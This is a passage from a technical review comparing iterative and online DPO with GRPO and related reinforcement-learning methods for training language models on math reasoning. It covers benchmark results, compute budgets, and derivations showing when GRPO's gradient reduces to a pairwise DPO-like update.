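| DPO-VP | Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 | 49.0 | 4 A800s, about a day |
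| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 49.4 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 47.7 | 52.8 | 8 A100s, 1 day |

The three are within about a point of each other on the five-test average, but this parity is fragile because it depends on five answers from the two small tests. PURE-VR leads DPO-VP by 3.8 points on the larger tests. DPO-VP makes up the difference with three more correct answers out of 40 on AMC23 and two more out of 30 on AIME.

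DPO-VP's developers did not train either of the models they compared it with. They took SimpleRL-Zero's scores from its own technical report and evaluated PURE-VR themselves. Scores can vary widely between evaluations. For example, the untrained base model scores 64.8 on Math500 in their table and 52.4 in RLHFlow's. This 12-point gap is larger than almost any difference between training methods in either project. The same problem affects a comparison with Online-DPO-R1's iterative DPO, whose average score of 47.0 also comes from the other team's report.

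DPO-VP used less compute than PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zero, but how much less depends on the comparison. It needed about 4 GPU-days, against 8 for PURE-VR and 48 for SimpleRL-Zero, which ran on faster H100s. The comparison with PURE-VR is the best matched, since A800 and A100 GPUs are similar, and it gives a saving of about half. The comparison with SimpleRL-Zero suggests a factor of twelve or more. Each DPO round took 2 to 2.5 hours of generation and one hour of training, so most of the time went to generating responses, which reinforcement learning also has to do. DPO-VP could also run on a single 80 GB GPU in about three days, which may matter more to a small laboratory than the total compute.

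Its developers were cautious about going further. They expected DPO to lack exploration and sustained improvement in long, large-scale training.

### Why long rounds are a coarse test

In Pang and colleagues' runs, one pass through a round's pairs took about 3,500 updates, and they allowed up to 5,000. In a 5,000-update round, a response is on average 2,500 updates old when training uses it. In Meta's semi-online runs with $s = 100$, no response was more than 99 updates old. Training in four long rounds provides fresh data only four times, at the start of each round.

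Pang and colleagues' training worked even though, at their learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$, the product of learning rate and interval could reach $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$, about a thousand times the lowest product at which Song and colleagues saw GRPO collapse. The models, batch sizes and data differ too much for a precise comparison, and the collapse threshold did not carry over even between GRPO experiments. Still, the result fits the indirect evidence that DPO tolerates old responses better than standard GRPO.

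Long rounds also change several things at once. At the start of a round, Pang and colleagues replaced both the responses and the reference model, and sometimes raised the sampling temperature. They then chose the best checkpoint on 1,000 held-out problems. Any of these could explain an improvement from one round to the next. Renewing the responses every few updates while keeping the rest fixed, as in Meta's instruction-following runs, measures the effect of the responses' age much more cleanly.

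A tie is therefore more informative than a defeat. If iterative DPO matches reinforcement learning under equal conditions, neither very fresh responses nor the reinforcement-learning loss was necessary for that result. If it does worse, the cause could be the DPO loss function or the age of the data late in each round, and the experiment can't distinguish them. PPO's lead over iterative DPO in Online-DPO-R1 is ambiguous in this way.

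The freshest data is not always the best. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* normally drew each round's responses from a mixture of policies. Drawing them all from the latest policy lowered a Gemma model's accuracy from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH and from 83.9% to 83.1% on GSM8K. The drop is small, but like the higher temperatures in later rounds, it suggests that variety may be worth some loss of freshness when a run renews its data only a few times.

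### Rejection sampling, policy gradients and DPO with one verifier

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all using NuminaMath problems. The comparison includes GRPO itself and avoids a problem in *DeepSeekMath*, where GRPO used a reward model but rejection sampling used a rule.

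All the methods except iterative DPO ran in the same training framework. In the standard setup, the current policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems, and training used them in mini-batches of 512. Each batch of data therefore gave two updates if 512 is the number of problems, or eight if it is the number of responses. Either way, the responses were only a few updates old when they were used.

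REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's reward, which is 1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. RAFT++ is rejection sampling with two additions from PPO and GRPO: the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to those of the policy that generated the response, and clipping. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE, but it drops problems whose four responses are all correct or all incorrect. The scores are averages over 16 responses per problem.

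| Method | Math500, Qwen | Minerva Math, Qwen | OlympiadBench, Qwen | Average, Qwen | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 | not run |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
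| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO's average lead of 7.5 points over iterative DPO is weaker evidence for its loss function than it looks, because almost two thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, where GRPO is ahead by 14.3 points. On the other two tests, its average lead is 4.1 points.

The earlier results from Online-DPO-R1 suggest caution about that large gap. Xiong and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that project, used its code to run iterative DPO. DPO's Minerva score hardly changed from the earlier results to the later ones, going from 30.9 to 31.2, while RAFT's rose from 30.5 to 40.8 and PPO's from 33.1 to 39.3. On the other two tests, RAFT scored within 0.2 points of its earlier result. In the later experiments, RAFT used the same settings as GRPO and renewed its responses as frequently, while DPO still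 ran in rounds on the older code.

Fresher data could explain why RAFT gained and DPO did not, but so could differences in the answer format each framework teaches or in tuning, although Xiong and colleagues say they tuned every method to its best performance. Testing online DPO in the new framework, with pairs renewed every few updates, would have resolved much of this uncertainty. In Meta's mathematics runs, that kind of DPO scored about as well as GRPO, which makes it doubtful that the DPO loss accounts for the whole 7.5 points.

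RAFT++ comes much closer to GRPO than DPO does. Although it trains only on correct responses, it ends 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on Llama, while plain RAFT ends 4.0 and 2.5 points behind. RAFT++ adds the ratio and clipping to RAFT, so most of GRPO's advantage over simple rejection sampling in this experiment comes from these two parts of the objective, which deal with slightly stale data. Using the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that the ratio is useful mainly for deciding when to stop changing a token's probability.

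### Which parts of GRPO matter

Xiong and colleagues then analyzed GRPO's components. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT can be seen as a form of REINFORCE in which the reward is 1 or 0, so all the methods can be compared by how they weight responses. The table shows the weight each method gives to the correct and incorrect responses in a group of four, before clipping.

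| Correct responses | RAFT | REINFORCE | Reinforce-Rej | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

**Prompt filtering.** When the policy fails all four attempts at a problem, REINFORCE lowers the probability of each attempt without an example of a better one, while GRPO makes no change. On the Llama model, dropping problems with only wrong responses increased training reward more than any other single change. Dropping problems with only correct responses did little alone, but dropping both kinds gave a slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Filtering both kinds raised REINFORCE's final accuracy from 53.9 to 56.4 on Qwen and from 24.2 to 28.5 on Llama.

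The size of this effect depends on giving wrong responses a reward of −1. If the reward were 0, problems with only wrong responses would contribute nothing to the gradient, as in RAFT. GRPO computes the same advantages with either reward, so its main benefit over REINFORCE is partly that it protects against a harmful way of scoring wrong responses.

**Wrong responses.** Reinforce-Rej adds the wrong responses from mixed groups to RAFT++'s training data and removes the problems that the policy always solves. Together these changes raise the score by 0.3 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama, too little to rule out chance. REINFORCE, which also trains on problems with only wrong responses, scores 2.2 points lower than RAFT++ on Qwen and 3.4 lower on Llama.

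Wrong responses had a clearer effect on the course of training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its entropy then settled at a low level, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong responses help to preserve exploration. Even without wrong responses, raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the entropy of RAFT++ steadier and improved its later results. The higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. A token at 1% can reach 1.28% instead of 1.2% before clipping stops it, while a token at 90% would have to exceed 100% to reach either limit.

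Pang and colleagues had found a much larger benefit. Their first round scored 73.1% with pairs and the likelihood term, but 65.2% with correct solutions alone. Training on only correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much as that of correct ones. In their setup, the starting model generated all the responses for the round. Sampling new responses more often may reduce the need to train explicitly against incorrect ones, but the two studies also differ in model, loss and benchmark.

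GRPO normalizes rewards by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Reinforce-Rej does neither, yet it scores 0.1 points higher than GRPO on both models. Adding the division to Reinforce-Rej increased training reward little further. Xiong and colleagues conclude that normalization contributes almost nothing.

Their setup could hardly have shown an effect from dividing by the standard deviation. With four responses and rewards of 1 and −1, the standard deviation of a mixed group is either 0.87 or 1, so the division changes the weights by at most 15%. With 64 responses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and only one of them correct, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the division makes the weights four times as large. The result is good evidence that the division is unimportant in small groups, but it doesn't show whether the division matters in groups of 64.

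One result doesn't fit the explanation that filtering makes GRPO better than REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues also tried REINFORCE with only the group mean subtracted, and the policy drifted further from its starting point without gaining reward. Subtracting the mean gives every response in an all-wrong or all-correct group a weight of zero, so this version already filters out those groups and should have improved too. By the formulas, it should behave almost exactly like GRPO with groups of four. Chance variation between runs or an implementation detail may be responsible. Until someone finds out which, exactly how much of GRPO's advantage comes from filtering and how much from normalization remains uncertain.

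The filter itself gives GRPO no advantage over DPO, which can't form a pair from an all-correct or all-wrong group in the first place.

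## When GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards becomes a pairwise loss

GRPO compares the correct responses to a prompt with the incorrect ones when the responses are fresh and the rewards are right-or-wrong, much as DPO compares the two responses in a pair. When GRPO samples only two responses, its update can point in the same direction as DPO's. If two losses produce nearly the same update, a large gap between the models they train probably comes from something other than the loss, such as the age of the data.

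### The GRPO gradient for one prompt

For response $i$, let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$ be the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Without the KL penalty and the division by response length, the GRPO gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i$$

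Suppose the verifier marks $k$ of the $G$ responses correct, so the success rate in the group is $p = k/G$. The mean reward is then also $p$. If the advantage is the reward minus the mean, every correct response has an advantage of $1-p$ and every incorrect one has $-p$, and the sum splits in two:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{G}\Big[(1-p)\sum_{\text{correct}} g_i \;-\; p\sum_{\text{incorrect}} g_j\Big]$$

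There are $pG$ correct responses and $(1-p)G$ incorrect ones. With $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for their average gradients, this becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{G}\Big[(1-p)\,pG\,\bar g_+ - p\,(1-p)G\,\bar g_-\Big] = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Dividing by the square root of this leaves

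$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

With eight responses, two of them correct, the weight in front of the difference is 0.19 without the division and 0.43 with it.

The difference between the two averages is also an average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response:

$$\bar g_+ - \bar g_- = \frac{1}{k(G-k)}\sum_{\text{correct } i}\;\sum_{\text{incorrect } j} (g_i - g_j)$$

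Two correct and six incorrect responses make 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. GRPO's update is the same as if it had compared the two responses in each pair, though it never forms the pairs explicitly.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, described GRPO with 0/1 rewards as a weighted contrastive loss, which raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, connected this form to DPO. Four other papers from 2026 derive it with similar algebra. *MulFeRL* (2026) covers the first update after sampling, with or without division by the standard deviation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) and Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, keep the clipping. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn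 Reasoning*, compare the GRPO and DPO gradients. The papers' agreement makes an error in the algebra unlikely, but it isn't evidence about how the two losses perform in training.

### Why the group mean matters

The correct and incorrect sides balance because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If it subtracted some other baseline $b$, the gradient would be

$$p(1-b)\,\bar g_+ - (1-p)\,b\,\bar g_-$$

and the two coefficients are equal only when $b = p$.

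*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes an advantage of +1 for every correct response and −1 for every incorrect one, regardless of the other responses in the group. With one correct response in eight, the gradient is then $0.125\,\bar g_+ - 0.875\,\bar g_-$, so the incorrect side has seven times the weight. Groups with only incorrect responses also affect the policy, although they contain no pair to compare. The paper proves that these groups increase the chance that at least one of $G$ responses is correct, and argues that GRPO loses a useful signal by ignoring them. However, Xiong and colleagues' REINFORCE used the same +1 and −1 and did worse than GRPO on both of their models, so the evidence on whether this extra signal helps is mixed.

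The pairwise form is still ordinary reinforcement learning. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the average of $g$ over everything the policy might write is zero:

$$p\,\bar g_+ + (1-p)\,\bar g_- = 0$$

This holds for fresh responses in the limit of a very large group. Substituting it into the GRPO gradient without the division gives

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-) = p\,\bar g_+ = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

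The update therefore follows the gradient of the policy's success rate. The correct responses alone would give the same direction on average. This may help explain why RAFT++, which trains only on correct responses, came so close to GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

Wu and colleagues argue that comparing correct responses with incorrect ones makes the gradient less noisy. They prove that subtracting $c$ times an incorrect response's gradient reduces the noise if the two gradients are positively correlated and $c$ is not too large. GRPO fixes $c$ at 1, so if both gradients are equally noisy, the correlation has to be at least 0.5 for the proof to apply. Wu and colleagues expect a correlation because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt. But the responses to a given prompt are drawn independently, so any correlation has to come from differences between prompts.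 The paper doesn't measure the correlation, which leaves its explanation of GRPO's success less secure than its derivation of GRPO's form.

### The DPO gradient

For DPO, let $m$ be the scaled lead of the preferred response over the rejected one:

$$m = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Training does not change the reference model while it is frozen, so the gradient of $h_\theta(y)$ is just the gradient of the policy's log-probability. By the chain rule, the direction that lowers the loss is

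$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

The difference in parentheses is the one GRPO averages over its pairs. DPO multiplies it by $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as training separates the pair. This factor is 0.5 when the lead $m$ is zero, 0.43 at a lead of 0.3, 0.25 at about 1.1 and 0.05 at 3. If the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a lead of −1, the factor rises to 0.73.

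How much this factor changes in practice depends on $\beta$ and on the length of the responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the preferred response becomes about 59,000 times as probable relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. In long responses, small changes per token can add up to this. If each response has 500 tokens, it is enough for the tokens of the preferred response to become about 1.1% more probable on average and those of the rejected response about 1.1% less probable.

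When the reference model equals the current policy, every $h_\theta$ is zero, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m)$ is exactly ½:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_w - g_l)$$

This is the case at the first update of any DPO run that starts from its reference model, and again whenever the run resets the reference model to the current policy. Refreshing the reference model, as Meta's mathematics runs did, brings DPO closer to this case.

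### Groups of two

The smallest group that GRPO can use has two responses. If one is correct and the other is not, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If both are correct or both are incorrect, the advantages are zero. For a mixed pair, the gradients of the two losses are

$$\text{GRPO: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_+ - g_-) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO, reference equal to policy: } \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

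The two gradients differ only by the constant factor $\beta$. Every mixed pair in a batch has the same weight under each loss, so the gradients for the whole batch also point in the same direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO gradient is a tenth as long, but Adam's scaling removes most of this difference unless the gradients are very small. Wu and colleagues also trained models with groups of two, and their accuracy came close to that of models trained with groups of 16.

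The match requires that both losses treat response length in the same way. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, which replaces $g_+ - g_-$ with

$$\frac{g_+}{|y_+|} - \frac{g_-}{|y_-|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the correct response has 200 tokens and the incorrect one has 800, each token of the correct response gets four times the weight of a token in the incorrect one. DPO gives them all the same weight, so the two updates point in different directions. They coincide again if both responses have the same length, or if GRPO drops the division, as Lanchantin and colleagues' version does. The variant of DPO in the appendix of *DeepSeekMath*, which averages over tokens, would also match the original GRPO.

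When each group has only two responses, GRPO turns graded rewards into preference labels too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' runs. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantage is then just the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that adding a bonus to the reward when two responses differ from each other, to encourage variety, has no effect. Both responses get the same bonus, so the difference between their rewards is unchanged. Two good answers each have an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical. Clipping and repeated updates on the batch don't change this, because they use the same advantages.

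### How much each prompt counts

With larger groups, DPO requires a way to select which responses to pair. Meta's mathematics runs paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. If the reference model equals the policy, the expected gradient of such a pair is $\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. For a single prompt, DPO's gradient therefore points in the same direction as GRPO's on average, but it is noisier because it uses only two of the responses.

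The losses differ in how a prompt's weight depends on the success rate in its group. The table shows the weight on $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, leaving out DPO's factor of $\beta/2$, which is the same for every prompt.

| Loss | $p = 1/2$ | $p = 1/8$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, divided by the standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, without the division | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| DPO, one pair from any mixed group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

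The weights are the same at $p = 7/8$ as at $p = 1/8$. GRPO without the division gives the most weight to problems that the policy solves about half the time, and the division makes the weights more even. DPO gives every mixed group the same weight.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes the standard deviation as the size of the training update. This fits standard GRPO, where the weight equals the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight is the standard deviation squared. In both, the size of the update also depends on how much the correct and incorrect gradients differ.

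These weights can change which way a parameter moves over a batch, even when the two losses agree on the direction for each problem. Suppose that, before weighting, one problem with $p = 1/2$ pushes a parameter up by 1 and a second problem with $p = 1/8$ pushes it down by 1.2. Standard GRPO adds $0.50 \times 1$ and $-0.33 \times 1.2$, so the parameter rises by about 0.10. DPO adds 1 and −1.2, so it falls by 0.2.

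In the limit of large groups, the weights also reveal what each loss tries to increase. Without the division, GRPO climbs the success rate $p$. Standard GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because its gradient is $\nabla p$ divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. DPO, with the reference equal to the policy, climbs the log-odds:

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

GRPO without the division gives equal weight to raising the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% and on a moderate one from 50% to 51%. Standard GRPO gives the hard problem's gain about 4 times as much weight as the moderate one's, and DPO gives it about 18 times as much.

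DPO can't put this much emphasis on hard problems in practice, because real groups are small and often contain no correct response. If the policy solves a problem one time in eight, 34% of its groups of eight responses will be entirely wrong. DPO's average weight on that problem is 0.66, compared with 0.99 for a problem the policy solves half the time.

With two responses, the chance of a mixed pair is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for the easier problem and 22% for the harder one. DPO and standard GRPO then both favor the easier problem in the same proportion as GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues show that a correct response in a group of two has an average advantage of $1-p$ and an incorrect one has $-p$, the same as without the division.

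DPO could also use every correct-incorrect pair and weight each pair equally. A group contains $k(G-k) = G^2p(1-p)$ such pairs, so for a fixed group size each prompt's total weight would be proportional to $p(1-p)$. This matches GRPO without the division, the version that Lanchantin and colleagues ran. The difference in prompt weights therefore comes partly from how the experimenter selects pairs and partly from the loss formula.

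### The equivalence claim and a counterexample

In a paper subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", Wu and colleagues argue that both methods raise the likelihood of preferred responses relative to the others, and that most of the remaining difference comes from whether training is online or offline and how each method obtains its preferences. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, concludes instead that GRPO is provably different from DPO.

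Gaikwad's method, Opal, reduces each loss to a standard form and checks whether the forms match. A loss passes if its preferences are consistent with a single score for each response, if the weight of a pair depends only on the prompt, and if a larger margin always means a stronger preference. Of 33 methods, 25 pass, and ten of them, including DPO, have the same form. GRPO fails because the weight it gives a pair depends on the other responses in the group.

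The counterexample has four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 1.0 for $a$, 0.6 for $b$, 0.3 for $c$ and −0.2 for $d$. The table compares a group with only $a$ and $b$ to a group with all four.

| | Group of $a$ and $b$ | Group of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.438 |
| Advantage of $a$ | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Advantage of $b$ | −1.00 | 0.40 |
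| Margin between $a$ and $b$ | 2.00 | 0.91 |

Gaikwad gives the last margin as 0.89 because the paper rounds the standard deviation to 0.45. With either figure, adding $c$ and $d$ more than halves the margin, although $a$ and $b$ have not changed.

Response $b$ also goes from a negative advantage to a positive one, but this does not distinguish GRPO from DPO. If DPO trained on all six pairs from the larger group, with the reference equal to the policy, $b$ would win against $c$ and $d$ and lose only to $a$. Its probability would get a net push upward too. The difference lies in the size of the comparison between $a$ and $b$. Vojnovic and Yun write each advantage as a sum of reward differences, from which it follows that GRPO's gradient is

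$$\frac{1}{G^2\,\text{std}(r)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

The weight on $g_a - g_b$ is 0.5 in the group of two but only 0.057 in the group of four, partly because the larger group spreads its update over more pairs.

Even with right-or-wrong rewards, the margin between a correct and an incorrect response depends on the group. It is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct. This is 2.0 if half the group is correct and 3.0 if an eighth is.

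Both papers can be right because they test different things. Wu and colleagues examine the form of the gradient, and their result holds for the direction of the update on one prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct-incorrect pair in a group has the same weight. Changing the group changes that shared weight, and so changes how much the prompt influences the batch, but the gradient still points along the average gradient for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. Gaikwad tests whether a pair's weight stays fixed as the group changes, and in GRPO it does not.

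Under Gaikwad's definition, equivalent losses rank responses the same way and share an optimum, but they can have different gradients and end up at different parameters in practice. Whether two losses are equivalent in this sense therefore doesn't establish how much their updates differ.

GRPO's classification is also debatable. Gaikwad places PPO outside the framework because PPO weights each response by its own advantage instead of scoring pairs. GRPO does the same, so one could equally say that the test doesn't apply to it. The counterexample needs only arithmetic, so it holds without the framework, but it depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the margin between $a$ and $b$ is 0.4 in both groups.

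Truong and colleagues take a middle position. In their theorem, the two gradients use the same pair differences "up to positive weighting", and they infer that DPO preserves GRPO's optimization direction. This doesn't follow for a batch of prompts, because the weights are all positive in the example where one parameter rises under GRPO and falls under DPO.

Their experiments don't show the two losses performing equally either. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to plan, search and use other tools over several turns. They trained DPO on pairs from four attempts by the current policy and compared it with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such tasks. DPO alone scored lower on all four benchmarks in the comparison, with 61.6% against 69.6% on Bamboogle's search questions and 21.3% against 33.1% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. It scored higher than Flow-GRPO on all four only after they added comparisons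 between individual steps and gave difficult pairs extra weight.

The experiment doesn't meet the assumptions of their theorem, so this result doesn't refute it. The theorem assumes that each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. In the experiment, the score that determined the pairs included small penalties for tool calls and long attempts, so two wrong answers could form a pair in which the preferred one was just shorter.

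### How the losses diverge during training

The match between the gradients is exact only when every ratio is 1 and the reference model equals the policy. After the first update on a batch, GRPO weights each token by its ratio and clips it. Li and colleagues show that the sum over pairs survives this step, because clipping acts on each response separately:

$$\sum_{\text{correct } i}\;\sum_{\text{incorrect } j}\big[\min(\rho_i,\,1+\varepsilon) - \max(\rho_j,\,1-\varepsilon)\big]$$

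Here $\rho_i$ is the ratio for a response. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, suppose the correct response has reached a ratio of 1.25 and the incorrect one has fallen to 0.9. The correct response is past its limit of 1.2 and no longer contributes to the gradient, so the update only lowers the probability of the incorrect response. In DPO, $\sigma(-m)$ scales both sides of the pair equally and never reaches zero, so neither side drops out of the gradient.

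The DPO factor also depends on both responses in a pair, whereas GRPO, as Li and colleagues note, computes each response's ratio without reference to the others in the group. For example, a group might contain one incorrect response and two correct ones, where training has already given the first correct response a lead of 2 over the incorrect one and the second a lead of zero. DPO gives the two pairs factors of 0.12 and 0.5, so it pushes harder on the second correct response. GRPO gives both correct responses the same advantage.

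When GRPO samples a new batch, it also takes a new snapshot, and every ratio returns to 1. Apart from any KL penalty, the loss doesn't depend on how far earlier updates separated similar responses. It gives a problem less weight only as the policy gets close to always solving it. In DPO with a frozen reference model, $m$ measures the separation since the start of training, so a pair of new responses can have a small weight even if the policy still fails the problem half the time.

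Small differences between updates can add up to different final policies. Vojnovic and Yun found that the policies at which GRPO would stop changing differ from the solution of the usual KL-penalized reward objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. One cause is the form of GRPO's KL penalty. Mroueh's analysis uses the exact KL divergence and ignores clipping, so the only remaining difference from the usual objective is the division by the standard deviation.

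In that analysis, each round finds the best policy for the current advantages and then recomputes them. The usual objective multiplies the odds of a correct response under the reference model by $e^{1/\beta}$. GRPO multiplies them by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the success rate in the previous round. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and $\beta = 1$, a much higher value than practitioners usually choose. The usual objective raises the success rate to 23%. With GRPO, it jumps to 76% in the first round, falls to 53% in the second and settles at about 45%.

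DPO with verifier labels doesn't stop at 23% either. The derivation of its loss assumes that people sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward, which keeps the best lead finite. A verifier always marks the correct response as preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and no finite lead minimizes it. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how quickly $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks.

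## Unequal numbers of generated responses

GRPO and DPO can make the same update when each trains on two fresh responses per prompt, but in practice they rarely train on the same number of responses. A gap between two trained models may therefore come from the amount of data rather than its freshness or the loss function. Giving both methods the same budget would remove this difference, but the budget can be defined in several ways.

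### What counts as the budget

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) splits the number of generated responses, $C$, into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of prompts per update, $n$ is the number of responses per prompt and $M$ is the number of updates. Two runs can have the same $C$ even if one makes eight times as many updates as the other. The formula also leaves out how long the responses are, how often a verifier or reward model judges them, how many of them are used to compute the gradient and how long the run takes.

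Suppose online DPO and GRPO both sample eight 500-token responses to each prompt. DPO trains on one correct and one incorrect response and discards the other six.

| Per prompt | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 8 | 8 |
| Verifier calls | 8 | 8 |
| Tokens generated | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Responses in the gradient | 2 | 8 |
| Tokens in the gradient | 1,000 | 4,000 |

If each update covers the same number of prompts, the two runs generate the same amount of text and make the same number of updates, but GRPO learns from four times as many tokens. DPO would need four times as many prompts to learn from as many tokens as GRPO, and would then generate four times as much text.

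Sampling only two responses for DPO creates a different problem, because both may be correct or both incorrect. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a sample of eight responses includes both correct and incorrect ones 34% of the time, while a sample of two does so only 9.5% of the time. Sampling extra responses therefore makes DPO more likely to have a correct response for the pair, even though the discarded responses never enter the gradient.

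The number of judgments can also differ from the number of responses. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls to a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 calls to a judge. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports completions, preference queries, tokens, elapsed time and optimization work separately for this reason. In one comparison, the proposed method needed 320,000 pairwise judgments and INPO, an alternative, needed 600,000.

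Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the responses that DPO discards by averaging the DPO loss over every pair of one correct and one incorrect response. Every response in a group that contained both kinds then contributed to the gradient, as in GRPO. This brought no clear improvement, which suggests that GRPO gained little in their comparison from having more responses in the gradient. The paper doesn't state how many responses DPO sampled per prompt, so it is unclear whether the two methods also generated equal numbers.

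*QLPO* (2026) gives a similar result for GRPO alone. The small reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B reached 58.4% accuracy when it generated and trained on 8 responses per prompt, and 58.2% with 16, but training with 16 took 2.13 times as long. The paper's own method, which generates 16 responses and trains on a selected 8, reached comparable accuracy with responses 45% shorter than those of the model trained on all 16.

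### Equal updates, equal tokens or equal time

The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two methods. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared standard GRPO with a version that gives credit to individual steps of a solution in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* This version judges a step by sampling four continuations from that point and counting how many reach the correct answer, then discards all four. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics and measured accuracy on held-out problems.

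| Both methods get the same | Step-level version compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The continuations made up 91% of the tokens that the step-level version generated. With the same 12.25 million tokens, it made 50 updates while standard GRPO made 584. A comparison at equal time was more favorable to the step-level version than one at equal tokens, because an inference engine generates text in large batches faster than a training step processes it. The step-level version used up the tokens in 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, and GRPO took 0.43 hours.

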